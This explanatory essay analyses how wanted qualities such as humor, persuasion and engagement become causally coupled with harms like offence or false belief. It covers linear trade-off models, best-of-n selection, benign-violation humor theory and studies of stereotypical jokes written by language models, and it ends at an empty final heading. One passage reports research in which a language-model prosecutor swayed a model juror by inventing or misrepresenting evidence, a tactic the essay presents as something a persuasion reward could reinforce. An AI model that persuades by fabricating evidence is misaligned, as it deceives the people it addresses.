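# When a wanted quality and a harm share a cause: humor, persuasion, vividness, suspense and engagement

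## What does it mean for a quality and a harm to share a cause?

Writers, media companies and AI developers often want to produce funnier jokes, more persuasive arguments or more engaging stories. The property they want to increase is the target quality. Sometimes whatever raises the target quality also tends to raise a harm, such as offence or false belief. This link is a coupling. How much of the quality would remain without the harm depends on how the two are causally related.

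Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, gave a small language model, OLMo-2 7B, the setup of a joke and asked it for a punchline. The punchline played on the word "bar", which can mean a standard or the counter in a pub, and on the stereotype of the drunken Irish. The pun needs both meanings, and the stereotype that brings the pub to mind also insults a nationality. Dogra and colleagues call the general pattern an "uncomfortable coupling", but that phrase could describe at least five different situations, which lead to quite different expectations about what a cleaner joke would lose.

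### Five kinds of coupling

Suppose the funniest person in an office also swears a lot. The laughs come from good timing and the swearing comes from habit, so the two have separate causes. A new colleague who learns to tell jokes by copying this person will pick up both, but could drop the swearing and still get as many laughs. The humor and the swearing merely co-occur, which can mislead anyone who works from a collection of examples. There is a related doubt about the funniness scores that Dogra and colleagues used. The scores came from a model trained to predict upvotes (readers' votes of approval) on r/Jokes, a Reddit forum, and they speculate that its higher scores for stereotypes may reflect that community's tastes. Other audiences may not find the same stereotypes funny.

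Salt, by contrast, makes soup taste better and raises blood pressure, but lemon and herbs also improve the taste. A cook who leaves out the salt serves a duller soup at first and can then use them to restore the taste, though perhaps not all of it. Salt is a common cause of the quality and the harm, but other things can also produce the quality. The bar joke looks like a similar case, because a joke about a bartender would also bring the pub to mind, with no Irishman in it.

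A writer's other options for getting a laugh may vary with the comic tradition. *Harm or Humor* (2026) assembled 3,000 written jokes to test whether software can detect harm in humor. Puns, "dad jokes" and other wordplay dominate the 2,000 English jokes, while puns, especially harmful ones, are less common in the 1,000 Arabic jokes. Neither set is a random sample of what people find funny, but a writer who wanted to replace a stereotype with a pun would probably find more examples to follow in the English set.

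In a third arrangement, the harm is a step on the way to the quality. Someone jumps out from behind a door, the victim takes fright, and everybody laughs at the fright. An offensive joke works like this if the offence supplies the surprise. According to incongruity theory, a long-standing account of humor, a punchline is funny because it breaks an expectation that the setup has created, and saying something unsayable is one way to do that. This differs from the salt example, where a drug that kept blood pressure down would leave the soup tasting just as good. If the victim of the prank isn't frightened, the prank fails even if the prankster does everything right. Anyone who wants the laugh without the fright has to replace the fright with some other surprise.

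The quality can also be a step towards the harm. A skilled salesperson can persuade people to buy a sound pension or a worthless one, and the buyers lose money only if the pension is worthless. An employer can therefore prevent the harm by changing what the salesperson sells, without reducing the salesperson's skill. Making the salesperson less persuasive would also reduce the harm, but then fewer people would buy the sound pension.

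Finally, the quality and the harm may be the same thing described in two ways. At a school reunion, a man imitates a former classmate's stammer, and his friends laugh because they enjoy the classmate's humiliation. Neither the humor nor the humiliation causes the other, and the man could not remove the humiliation and keep the joke. He could only tell a different one. Claims that a quality and a harm are identical deserve some suspicion, since people who like a harmful joke have a motive to insist that no harmless version would work.

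In all of these cases except co-occurrence, the quality and the harm have a shared mechanism, meaning that the same feature of the content causes both. Correlation can't be used to distinguish the five cases, because in each of them the funnier jokes can be more offensive on average. To find out which case applies, researchers need a removal experiment, in which they take out the harmful ingredient, keep everything else as constant as possible and measure the quality that remains. Even then, the answer can differ between listeners. One person laughs at the two meanings of "bar", so the stereotype is replaceable, while another laughs because the Irish come off badly and may not find the joke funny without the stereotype.

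### Who bears the harm

Content may harm its audience, as when a reader believes a false advertisement and buys the product. It may also harm a third party. If nobody in the room is Irish, the bar joke does not harm its listeners, but it belittles people who are elsewhere. Or it may harm society at large, as when a false rumor about an election spreads far enough to affect people who never read it.

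Jokes may also do harm through the conversation that follows them. *When Jokes Cross the Line* (2026) compared dark and regular humor in YouTube Shorts, using a program called Detoxify to rate the toxicity of comments under 1,139 of the videos. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median rating was 0.137 for dark humor and 0.105 for regular humor. The gap is modest compared with the variation among the dark-humor videos, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 0.092. Dark jokes may attract people who would comment nastily anywhere. But if the jokes do cause some of the nastiness, part of the harm is to people who read the comments.

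The same text can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, because the harm depends on who is present and what they do next. Nurses may joke about death in the staff room, and the joke may help them through a shift, but it is cruel if a patient's family overhears it. Closing the door prevents that harm without changing the joke. This makes the harm hard to measure automatically, since a toxicity program that takes only the text as input gives the joke the same rating in both settings.

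### How a language model learns from examples and from rewards

AI developers run into couplings when they train a language model to be funny or convincing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual training sequence. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous quantity of text. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one such model gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with an executive order, a gambling law and notes about the calendar. Tülu 3, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

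The simplest further training is fine-tuning. Developers collect examples of the responses they want and continue training the model to predict the next token, now on those examples. The procedure doesn't separate what the developers liked about an example from whatever else it contains. If they fine-tune on very funny jokes and a third of them rely on stereotypes, the model is likely to learn the stereotypes along with the timing.

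In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces several responses to a prompt, each response receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Then the cycle repeats. There is no formula for funniness or helpfulness, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to supply the score. They show people two or more responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. To discourage a particular harm, they can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows it. They can also use the scores for selection alone, generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Dogra and colleagues did this in part of their analysis, taking the highest-scoring of five completions for each setup.

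Fine-tuning gives the model a particular response to imitate. RL, as Lambert explains, teaches it what a better response looks like, using the model's own attempts as candidates. This lets the model find good responses that no one wrote down, but the result depends heavily on the reward. Lambert describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective", a measurable stand-in for what people really want. If training pushes too hard on a proxy, the score can keep rising after the responses have stopped getting better.

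### How a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement

A social media feed selects posts rather than writing them, but it relies on a similar kind of score. The feed on X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to describe because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the 2025 release and divides the feed's work into four stages. When a user opens the For You page, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. Models rank these posts by predicting how the user will react to each one. Filters run before and after the ranking to remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged for safety. The system then assembles the page and mixes in advertisements.

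The ranking stage matters most for couplings. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X (2026) lists fifteen reactions that its model predicts, including likes, replies, reposts, clicks, time spent on the post, blocks and reports. Recorded use of this sort is engagement. To get a post's score, the system multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the reaction)

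Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower. These weights work roughly like a penalty in RL.

Li and Gao (2026) observe in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that this sum combines a forecast, the probability that a user will reply, with the company's judgment of what a reply is worth. X's 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. Suppose one post has a 5% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a like, and a second has a 1% chance of a reply and a 70% chance of a like. With a reply weighted at 13.5, the first post scores higher, 0.775 to 0.485. With a reply at 5 and a like still at 0.5, the second scores higher, 0.40 to 0.35, even though the forecasts are the same.

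*Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute commentary on an earlier release, noted that platforms often adjust their weights and that predicted negative feedback already counted heavily. Outsiders can still see only part of the system. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. The components that decide filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect.

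X's list has one entry for all replies, including angry ones. A post that starts a fight can therefore get as much credit as one that answers a question, unless enough people seem likely to block, mute or report its author.

### Why a reward for the quality leaves the route open

In training, a reward for funniness goes up when a joke gets funnier, whether the laugh came from wordplay or from a slur. What a developer can do about the harm depends on how it is connected to the quality. If the two merely occur together, a better set of examples might be enough. If they share a cause, a penalty on the harm can help because the model has other ways to produce the quality. If the harm is a step towards the quality, the same penalty may only produce flat jokes until the model finds another source of surprise during training. If the insult is the only point of the joke, no penalty can remove the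 harm and keep the joke. And a model that has learned to persuade honestly can still do damage when somebody gives it false information to argue from, because the harm then comes from how the model is used.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied which tactics a reward for persuasion would favor. One language model played the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and tried to persuade a second model, playing a juror, to convict. Across 8,800 exchanges, they measured how strongly each tactic was associated with a larger shift in the juror's belief, controlling for the case, the prosecutor model and the instructions. Misrepresenting the evidence, inventing evidence and pressuring the juror to change its belief had some of the strongest associations. Several legitimate tactics,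 including logical appeals, were also associated with larger shifts.

These are correlations, and the juror was a machine, so they do not show what kind of coupling persuasion involves. But honest argument also moved the juror, which fits a common cause with other routes better than it fits identity. Wei and colleagues call the objective underspecified because it rewards a change of belief without specifying how to produce it, so training can settle on whichever high-scoring tactics are easiest to discover. If inventing a witness is easier than building a case from the evidence, a model may learn to invent witnesses even where the evidence would have been enough.

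## How can one measure what removing the harm would cost?

The loss from removing a harm is the share of the target quality that disappears when a writer or developer cuts the harm to a given level. A developer who can make a model's jokes inoffensive by giving up 2% of their funniness will probably do it, but might hesitate at 60%. A simple linear model shows how the loss depends on how strongly the harm and the quality are coupled. The model leaves out most of what makes a joke work, so its numbers are only illustrative.

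### A linear model of quality and harm

Suppose a joke has only two ingredients, wordplay and insult. More of one leaves less room for the other, which we can represent by requiring the squares of the two amounts to add up to at most 1. Suppose also that funniness is 0.8 times the wordplay plus 0.6 times the insult, and that harm is the amount of insult. The funniest possible joke then has 0.8 of wordplay and 0.6 of insult, which gives a funniness of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and a harm of 0.6. The funniest joke without insult has 1 of wordplay and a funniness of 0.8, so removing all the harm makes the joke 20% less funny.

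The same calculation works for any number of ingredients. Their amounts form a vector x (a list of numbers) with a length of at most 1. Quality is a·x and harm is b·x, where a and b list what a unit of each ingredient adds to quality and to harm, and the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. The fraction of the quality lost by removing the harm depends only on the angle between a and b. The cosine of that angle, r, is 1 if quality and harm always rise in step and 0 if a and b are perpendicular. If the ingredients vary independently and by equal amounts, r is also the correlation between quality and harm across random content, so researchers can estimate it from a collection of examples. In the joke above, r is 0.6.

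With the harm held at zero, the best attainable quality is

√(1 − r²) × the maximum quality.

The vector a has a part parallel to b, whose length is r times that of a, and a perpendicular part, whose length is √(1 − r²) times that of a by Pythagoras's theorem. Harmless content can have only the perpendicular part.

A writer may also cut the harm without removing it all. If a and b both have length 1, the best quality at a harm level h, anywhere between 0 and r, is

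quality = rh + √(1 − r²) × √(1 − h²).

This curve is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which the quality cannot rise further without more of the harm. The table shows how much of the quality remains when the harm is cut by different amounts from its level in the best unrestricted content.

| r | Harm cut by a tenth | Harm cut by half | Harm cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |
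| 0.6 | 99.7% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 79% | 44% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 0% |

Unless r is 1, the first reductions in harm lower the quality very little. Quality is at its maximum in the best content, so a small change in any direction barely lowers it, while a small change away from the harm starts reducing the harm immediately. At r = 0.6, removing the first tenth of the harm lowers the quality by 0.3% of its maximum, and removing the last tenth lowers it by 3.5%. Somebody who finds that removing all the harm sacrifices too much quality may still be able to halve the harm with little loss.

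These figures assume that the writer replaces what is removed. In the two-ingredient joke, striking out the insult and adding nothing leaves 0.8 of wordplay and a funniness of 0.64. In general, bare deletion keeps 1 − r² of the quality, which at r = 0.9 is 19%, compared with 44% when the writer replaces what was cut. An experiment that only deletes things will therefore overstate how much quality a writer with time to revise would lose.

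Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives the same curve for a related problem, the capability that a language model loses when developers make it safer. Here the vectors are directions in the model's internal activity, and the share of the safety gain available without losing capability is again √(1 − r²). Young gives two reasons why the directions might overlap. A network with too little room may store unrelated features in overlapping directions, and a larger network should have less of this overlap. Or the tasks may draw on the same skills, in which case a larger network will not help. Persuasive and manipulative writing could be an example of the second, since both involve modeling the reader's beliefs and anticipating objections. Young proposes measuring the capability loss in increasingly large models to see whether it keeps falling, but does not run the experiment.

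### Why a weak correlation matters when somebody picks the best

Dogra and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.21 between the toxicity and humor labels that a language model gave to jokes, so each label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. This weak correlation matters more if a developer generates many jokes and keeps only the funniest.

Suppose a developer generates 100 candidate jokes and picks the funniest, and that funniness and harm both follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.21. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) puts the expected distance between the lowest and highest of 100 draws at 5.015 standard deviations. By symmetry, the highest is on average half that distance above the mean, or 2.51 standard deviations. The funniest joke's harm is therefore on average 0.21 × 2.51 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean.

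The extremes change more than the average. Among unselected jokes, 2.3% are more than two standard deviations above the mean in harm, compared with about 6.7% of the winners. The second figure allows for some variation in how funny the winner is, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, based on an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). A service that published a million winners would publish about 67,000 very harmful jokes, compared with 23,000 if it had picked at random. With only five candidates per joke, the average harm would rise by 0.24 standard deviations.

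The developer can avoid nearly all of this by ranking the candidates on funniness minus 0.21 times harm, with both in standard deviations. This score is uncorrelated with harm, so the winners are no more harmful than average. They are 2.45 standard deviations funnier than average instead of 2.51, which is 98% of the gain. The fraction is √(1 − r²) again. The developer needs a good measure of harm, because this ranking won't remove any harm that the measure misses.

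Animal breeders have the same problem, since selecting for one trait changes others that share genes with it. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the change in the second of two traits as V₂β₂ + V₁₂β₁, where β₁ and β₂ are the strength of selection on each trait, V₂ is the genetic variance of the second trait, and V₁₂ is the genetic covariance of the two. A breeder who ignores the second trait (β₂ = 0) still changes it by V₁₂β₁. To keep it constant, the breeder has to select against it, which is what subtracting the harm does for jokes.

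McCarthy and Doolittle (1977), in *Effects of selection for independent changes in two highly correlated body weight traits*, tried to change mice's weight at one age without changing it at another, though the two weights had a genetic correlation of about 0.9. When they bred only for high weight at five weeks, the mice gained 0.77 grams per generation at five weeks and 0.93 grams at ten. They bred another line for a high score on 1.6 times the five-week weight minus the ten-week weight. The ten-week weight barely changed, but the five-week gain fell to 0.13 grams per generation, 17% of the gain in the first line. Breeding for ten-week weight while holding five-week weight constant kept 33% of the gain.

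The linear model allows up to 44% at this correlation. The shortfall is not surprising, because a breeder can weigh a mouse but can't see which genes made it heavy. The breeders' own formulas predicted a total gain of 7.95 grams at five weeks, but the mice gained 1.86, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to forecast the loss.

McCarthy and Doolittle also tried filtering in two steps. From each litter they picked the two or three mice of each sex that were heaviest at five weeks, then kept the lightest of these at ten weeks. After about 20 generations, neither weight had changed measurably. The two-step filter selected less strongly for five-week weight than the combined score did, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, a developer who shortlists the funniest jokes and then discards the most offensive ones is doing something similar, and should at least try a combined score.

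### A lower bound on the errors of a blind judge

The linear model assumes a great deal about how content works. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a bound that assumes almost nothing, although it concerns judging existing items and not writing new ones. Take a program that predicts a yes-or-no fact about the members of two groups. Require its predictions to be independent of group membership, which means that it answers yes equally often for both. Its error rates in the two groups must then satisfy

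error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ |base rate in group 1 − base rate in group 2|,

where the base rate is the share of a group for whom the true answer is yes.

Zhao and Gordon's example uses American census records from 1994, in which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000 a year, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. Suppose a program predicts that 20% of each group earned that much. It must be wrong about at least 11.0% of the men, because it predicts too few high earners, and at least 8.7% of the women, because it predicts too many. These error rates add up to 19.7%, and no other shared percentage would give a lower total. Any program that predicts the same percentage for both groups therefore has an error rate of 9.85% or more for at least one of them.

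In practice the errors were larger than the minimum. A neural network with no fairness requirement had error rates adding up to 27.5%, and it predicted yes at rates that differed by 18.9 points between the sexes. Zhao and Gordon then trained versions with a penalty for internal features that revealed a person's sex. A moderate penalty cut the difference to 3.2 points and raised the total error only to 29.5%. A penalty ten times as large cut the difference to 2.8 points but raised the total error to 36.0%. Here, too, the early reductions added little error and the last one added much more, though this is one dataset and such a heavy penalty may simply have disrupted the training.

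The bound also applies to a program that rates jokes. In Dogra and colleagues' data, a language model labelled 80.9% of the strongly stereotypical jokes "hilarious", and 68.7% of those with no stereotype. These base rates differ by 12.2 points, so a new rater that gave out the label equally often in both groups would have to disagree with the old one on at least 6.1% of the jokes in one of them. These disagreements are mistakes only if the old labels were right. If the old rater overrated jokes because they contained stereotypes, some of the disagreements would be corrections.

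### Four tests for a shared mechanism

The linear model and the bound both start from a correlation, so neither can show that a quality and a harm share a cause. To get evidence about causes, researchers have to change the content, which they can do in four main ways.

The most direct method is to remove the harm and check whether the wanted quality drops. If the jokes are just as funny without the insults, the insults were not adding to the humor. But it is hard to change nothing else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily this goes wrong when a language model does the rewriting. The researchers planted typos in movie reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it started with a consonant, or the other way round. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but starting with a vowel appeared to lower it, because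 GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite.

Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the original feature, then comparing the two rewrites, both of which have lost their typos. The review with the vowel restored also scored −5.6, and across the dataset the false effect almost vanished. This works if the rewriter makes similar accidental changes in both directions and those changes don't interact with the feature being tested. Jokes may not meet these conditions. A language model that removes an insult from a joke may spoil the timing, and putting the insult back won't necessarily repair it.

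A removal experiment can also fail to remove much. Dogra and colleagues told two models to complete jokes "without being offensive". The share of stereotypical jokes fell from 61% to 52% for one model and from 61% to 44% for the other, while the share of toxic jokes fell by less than two points for both. Even if these jokes had been as funny as before, we would have learned little about jokes with no harm in them. Listeners also differ, so a 20% loss of humor could mean that everyone laughs a little less or that a fifth of the audience stops laughing.

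Researchers can also add the harm alone, for example by inserting an insult into a plain sentence or telling some persuaders to make up facts, and see whether the laughs or the persuasion increase. If a bare insult gets a laugh, the laugh does not depend on any wordplay around it, but an insult that gets no laugh alone may still matter in a joke that prepares for it. Reber and colleagues point out that adding and removing the harm can give different answers even when both experiments are sound, because they start from different texts. A writer built the offensive joke around its insult, whereas a clean joke may have no place for one.

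If the harm seems to be a step toward the quality, or to work through another step, researchers can hold the suspected step fixed. Suppose offence is funny because it is surprising. Then an offensive joke should be no funnier than an equally surprising clean joke. Testing this requires a measure of surprise, and Dogra and colleagues used the improbability of the punchline according to a language model. As stereotypes got stronger, this measure fell in the OLMo-2 family of models and rose in the other three models they tested. The conclusion could therefore depend on which model is used.

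Matching offensive and clean jokes on surprise can also create a false difference. The clean jokes must get their surprise from something other than offence, perhaps an unusually clever pun. If that cleverness is itself funny, the matched clean jokes will be better made than clean jokes in general. The offensive jokes will then look less funny than they should, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that offence adds nothing to a joke, or even spoils it. Randomly assigning the ingredients would avoid this, but surprise is hard to assign directly.

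The last test is to trace the frontier, which is the best quality achieved at each level of harm. Researchers produce many versions of the content at different levels of harm, measure the quality of each and plot the best. Where the frontier is flat, some of the harm is unnecessary. Where it is steep, nobody has yet found a way to reduce the harm without losing much quality. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) reports different frontiers for two methods of training the same model, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, reached a better frontier by merging models. *OrthAlign* (2025) reports a method that made a model harmless 88.1% of the time with a helpfulness score of 69.9%, better on both measures than two other methods. One of those got 85.5% and 59.7%, and the other got 74.6% and 66.9%, so comparing only those two would suggest that a model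 must become less helpful to become more harmless. A measured frontier gives an upper limit on how much quality must be lost, and a new method may lower it.

### When the judge of quality favors the harm

All four tests need a person or a program to judge the quality, and any of them can give a wrong result if that judge rewards the harm directly. In a variant of the earlier two-ingredient joke, people laugh only at the wordplay, and the insult adds nothing. An automatic judge, however, gives one point for each unit of wordplay and half a point for each unit of insult. The joke it scores highest has 0.89 units of wordplay and 0.45 units of insult. Replacing that joke with one that is all wordplay lowers the judge's score by 11%, even though people find the new joke 12% funnier.

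A removal experiment with this judge would show a loss where there is really a gain. Adding a bare insult would seem to make a text funnier, the insult would keep its apparent advantage among equally surprising jokes, and the frontier would slope. The four tests could therefore agree and still be wrong. A prudish judge would cause the opposite error by marking down offensive jokes that people enjoy, so removing the offence would seem to sacrifice no humor.

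One precaution is to use several judges with different biases, including people. Another is to test the judge with pairs of texts that differ only in the harm. Simply comparing averages is unreliable here too, because a judge can look biased toward length when the longer answers in a dataset happen to be better. Reber and colleagues found that several reward models seemed to score answers much higher for being longer, but much of this effect disappeared when they compared double rewrites.

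Bias is harder to define in a human judge. If listeners laugh more because a joke humiliates somebody, then the humiliation does make the joke funnier for that audience, and removing it would lose some of the humor. Other listeners may find the joke just as funny without it. Researchers can report the loss separately for each audience, including the people the joke is about, but they cannot calculate whose laughter should count.

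### Where the linear model fails

The linear model treats r as fixed, but r may change. Itoh showed in *Changes in genetic correlations by index selection* that selecting on one trait pushes its genetic correlation with another towards zero. By the same logic, a correlation measured among published jokes, which editors have selected for funniness, may be weaker than the correlation among first drafts. McCarthy and Doolittle's estimates instead rose from 0.78 in the first five generations to 0.97 in the last five, possibly by chance because the populations were so small. Young cautions that the geometry describes small changes around a starting point, and that the directions may rotate after large ones.

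The linear model can also overstate how much of the wanted quality is lost. It treats every unit of an ingredient as equally harmful, but friends may tease each other sharply before anyone is hurt. If harm begins only above some threshold, a writer can keep the ingredient up to that level and lose less than the model predicts.

The formula fails most seriously when two ingredients only work together, because it assumes that each makes its own contribution whatever else is in the joke. Suppose a joke is funny only if it has both a pun and a stereotype, and that half of all jokes have a pun and half, independently, have a stereotype. The correlation between being funny and having a stereotype is then 0.58, and the formula predicts that a clean joke could keep 82% of the funniness. In fact, no clean joke is funny. If only one joke in ten has a pun, the correlation drops to 0.23 and the prediction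 rises to 97%, but the true figure is still zero. Removing the harm could therefore remove all the humor even when the correlation is as low as the one between toxicity and humor labels.

When a joke depends on both a stereotype and a pun, testing one ingredient at a time gives confusing results. Removing either one ruins the joke, so each appears to be responsible for all of the funniness, yet adding a stereotype to a joke without a pun doesn't make it funnier. To detect the combined effect, researchers need four versions of each joke: one with both ingredients, one with only the stereotype, one with only the pun, and one with neither. They also need a version with a harmless substitute for the stereotype, such as a bartender in place of a drunken Irishman, to find out whether the pun works only with the stereotype.

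## Does a joke have to offend to be funny?

Plenty of jokes offend nobody. One in the *Harm or Humor* collection reads: "I have a fear of elevators. I'm taking steps to avoid it." The humor comes from the two meanings of "steps", and the joke has no victim. A bigger laugh might still need a victim. Freud held that innocent wordplay is only modestly amusing and that people laugh hardest at somebody's expense. He also believed that people can't tell exactly what amuses them in a joke. If so, asking an audience whether the insult mattered won't give a reliable answer. A writer would have to remove the insult and see who still laughs, and theories of humor predict different results.

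### What theories of humor predict

Superiority theory holds that people laugh at others' misfortunes because it makes them feel better about themselves. In the strictest version, the humiliation is the whole joke, as when a man at a reunion imitates a classmate's stammer, and nothing funny is left without it. A looser version lets the loser be the comedian or an invented fool, so that no real person suffers. Incongruity theory leaves more room for harmless jokes, since an insult is only one way to break an expectation.

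McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, objected that the incongruity and superiority theories predict laughter where nobody laughs. Accidentally killing a loved one is incongruous and puts the killer above the victim, but it isn't funny. They proposed that people laugh when something seems both wrong and harmless at once. A violation, in their sense, is anything that breaks a person's idea of how the world ought to be. Tickling, for example, is a mock attack, and a pun breaks a convention of language. A violation can seem harmless because another norm permits it, because the listener cares little about the broken norm, or because the violation feels distant or unreal.

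A comedian who wants to stop hurting people still needs some violation, or there is no joke, but it doesn't have to be a moral one. Past some point, more offence makes a joke less funny because the audience no longer sees the violation as harmless.

*Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not* (2016) reports six studies that compared the benign-violation account with incongruity theory, using entertainment, consumer products and social interactions. The benign-violation account better distinguished funny experiences from unfunny ones. The usual definitions of incongruity wrongly predicted laughter at tragic, joyful or amazing events.

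### Experiments with immoral stories

McGraw and Warren tested their idea on stories about immoral behavior. In one study, 66 people on a university campus read four short stories, each in a version with a violation and a version without. In one story, a son either snorts his dead father's ashes or buries them. On average, 44% of readers laughed at the violations and 5% at the other versions.

The four violations also differed in how wrong they seemed. When the mother of the bride pocketed the staff's tips at a wedding, 94% of readers called it wrong and 32% laughed. When a pork company hired a rabbi as its spokesman, only 21% called it wrong and 62% laughed. The ashes story and one about a woman selling her virginity came in between, and across all four, the less wrong a story seemed, the more people laughed. This fits the idea that a joke needs some violation but is less funny with too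 much, though four stories can't establish a rule, especially when they also differ in many other ways.

In another study, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis watched 73 people read about the son and the ashes. Of the readers who could see his behavior as both wrong and acceptable, 44% smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of those who could see it only one way.

McGraw and Warren came closest to testing whether a joke stays funny when the harm is removed. They used a story about a man who rubs himself against his kitten for sexual pleasure. Eighteen students read a version in which the kitten purrs, and 18 read one in which it whines. In each group, 13 students called the behavior wrong, but the purring version amused 11 students and the whining version only 5. Removing the harm therefore made the story funnier to more students without making the behavior seem less wrong, though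 a few different answers would have erased this result. The experiment also tested only harm to a fictional kitten, and a story in which nobody gets hurt can still hurt a listener or a group it mocks.

Whether a story seems harmless also depends on the reader. A story about a church that raffled off a Hummer to attract members amused 92% of students who never went to church and 62% of those who did, although about two-thirds of each group found it disgusting. In a last experiment, students plotted two points on a graph, either far apart, which was meant to create a feeling of distance, or close together. They then read about a man who has sex with a dead chicken and eats it. The story amused 73% of those whose points were far apart and 39% of the others. Other researchers have often failed to replicate effects from such subtle prompting, so this result deserves little weight.

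Students who didn't go to church laughed more at the church story, perhaps because they had less at stake, but their indifference didn't make it harmless to people who minded. A joke about a minority may likewise seem harmless to people outside that minority.

### A toy model of offence and harmlessness

In the linear model, wordplay and insult add up, whereas under benign violation a joke must be both a violation and seen as harmless. Suppose a joke contains an amount of violation v, between 0 and 1, and the audience sees it as harmless to a degree b. Let its funniness be v × b and its harm be v × (1 − b). If worse violations seem less harmless, so that b = 1 − v, then funniness is v(1 − v) and harm is v².

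| Violation (v) | Funniness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The funniest joke has a violation of 0.5. Toning it down to 0.3 keeps 84% of the funniness and removes 64% of the harm. A joke at 0.7 is only as funny as one at 0.3 but does more than five times as much harm, so a comedian at 0.7 would get a bigger laugh by toning the joke down toward 0.5. But a joke with no violation isn't funny at all, so a funny joke always does some harm. In the linear model, by contrast, a harmless joke keeps some of its funniness unless quality and harm always rise together.

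The toy model also shows why a correlation between offence and funniness is hard to interpret. The same mechanism makes the more offensive jokes funnier in a collection of mild jokes, with violations below 0.5, and less funny in a collection of harsh ones.

The trade-off weakens if a comedian can make the joke more harmless without reducing the violation. If the violation v stays at 0.5 and harmlessness b rises from 0.5 to 0.8, funniness rises from 0.25 to 0.40 and harm falls from 0.25 to 0.10. One way to do this is to change the target. An Irish comedian's joke about his own drinking can be just as rude as the bar joke but less insulting, although some Irish listeners may still object.

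This assumes that the audience and the target agree about how harmless the joke is. An audience that doesn't care about the target finds the joke funnier, but the target is harmed just as much. For example, if the audience rates the joke's harmlessness at 0.8 and the target rates it at 0.5, the funniness is 0.40 but the harm is still 0.25.

### Stereotypes and toxicity in jokes by language models

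Dogra and colleagues looked for the link in jokes written by language models. They started from more than 540,000 jokes on r/Jokes, kept those that a classifier marked as stereotypical, and threw out any whose setup was stereotypical without the punchline. They gave 10,000 of the remaining setups to six open models (OLMo-2 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and two Mistral models), and each model completed each setup five times. The researchers also asked for completions in the style of 50 comedians, such as Robin Williams and Joan Rivers, which brought the total to about 15 million jokes.

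They scored each joke with specialized programs that predicted its upvotes and whether it was stereotypical or toxic. They also had a general-purpose language model rate each joke on three-step scales, for example as "not funny", "amusing" or "hilarious".

Imitating a comedian made the jokes slightly more harmful. According to the specialized programs, the share of stereotypical jokes rose from 54.9% to 59.1% and the share of toxic jokes from 70.9% to 75.8%. In the language model's ratings, the share of stereotypical jokes rose less, from 57.8% to 58.7%.

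Harmful jokes also got higher humor scores. The abstract reports a gain of 10–21%, close to the largest gains for individual models. Averaged over the six models, though, the best of the five completions scored up to 7% higher with stereotypes and about 6% higher with toxicity. Since the program predicts the logarithm of upvotes, a 7% higher score doesn't mean 7% more upvotes or 7% more laughter. In the language model's ratings, humor correlated weakly with toxicity (0.21) and even more weakly with stereotypes (about 0.10).

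The share of jokes rated hilarious peaked at mild toxicity, which those correlations don't show. The language model rated about 62% of the non-toxic jokes hilarious, 90.5% of the mildly toxic ones and 83.0% of the severely toxic ones. The toy model would lead us to expect this peak. Strong stereotypes also raised the share of jokes rated hilarious, but subtle ones did not.

Dogra and colleagues then asked whether harmful punchlines were funnier because they were more surprising. They used two measures from information theory. Uncertainty is the average spread of probability over the possible next tokens, and is high when many continuations are plausible. Surprisal is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that appeared, and is high when the punchline was improbable.

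For toxicity, surprisal was 2.63 for clean jokes, 3.19 for mildly toxic ones and 2.81 for severely toxic ones. The share of jokes rated hilarious rose and fell in the same order, so offence may have made these jokes funnier by making them more surprising. Surprise is a weaker explanation for the effect of stereotypes, because in the OLMo-2 models the strongly stereotypical jokes were the least surprising but were rated hilarious most often. Surprisal fell only slightly, from 2.83 to 2.76 (if the logarithms are natural, a typical token's probability rose from 5.9% to 6.3%), but it should have risen if surprise explained the ratings. Uncertainty rose with stereotypes, from 2.74 to 2.93, which Dogra and colleagues interpret as a wider range of plausible punchlines.

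### Why the loss of humor is still unknown

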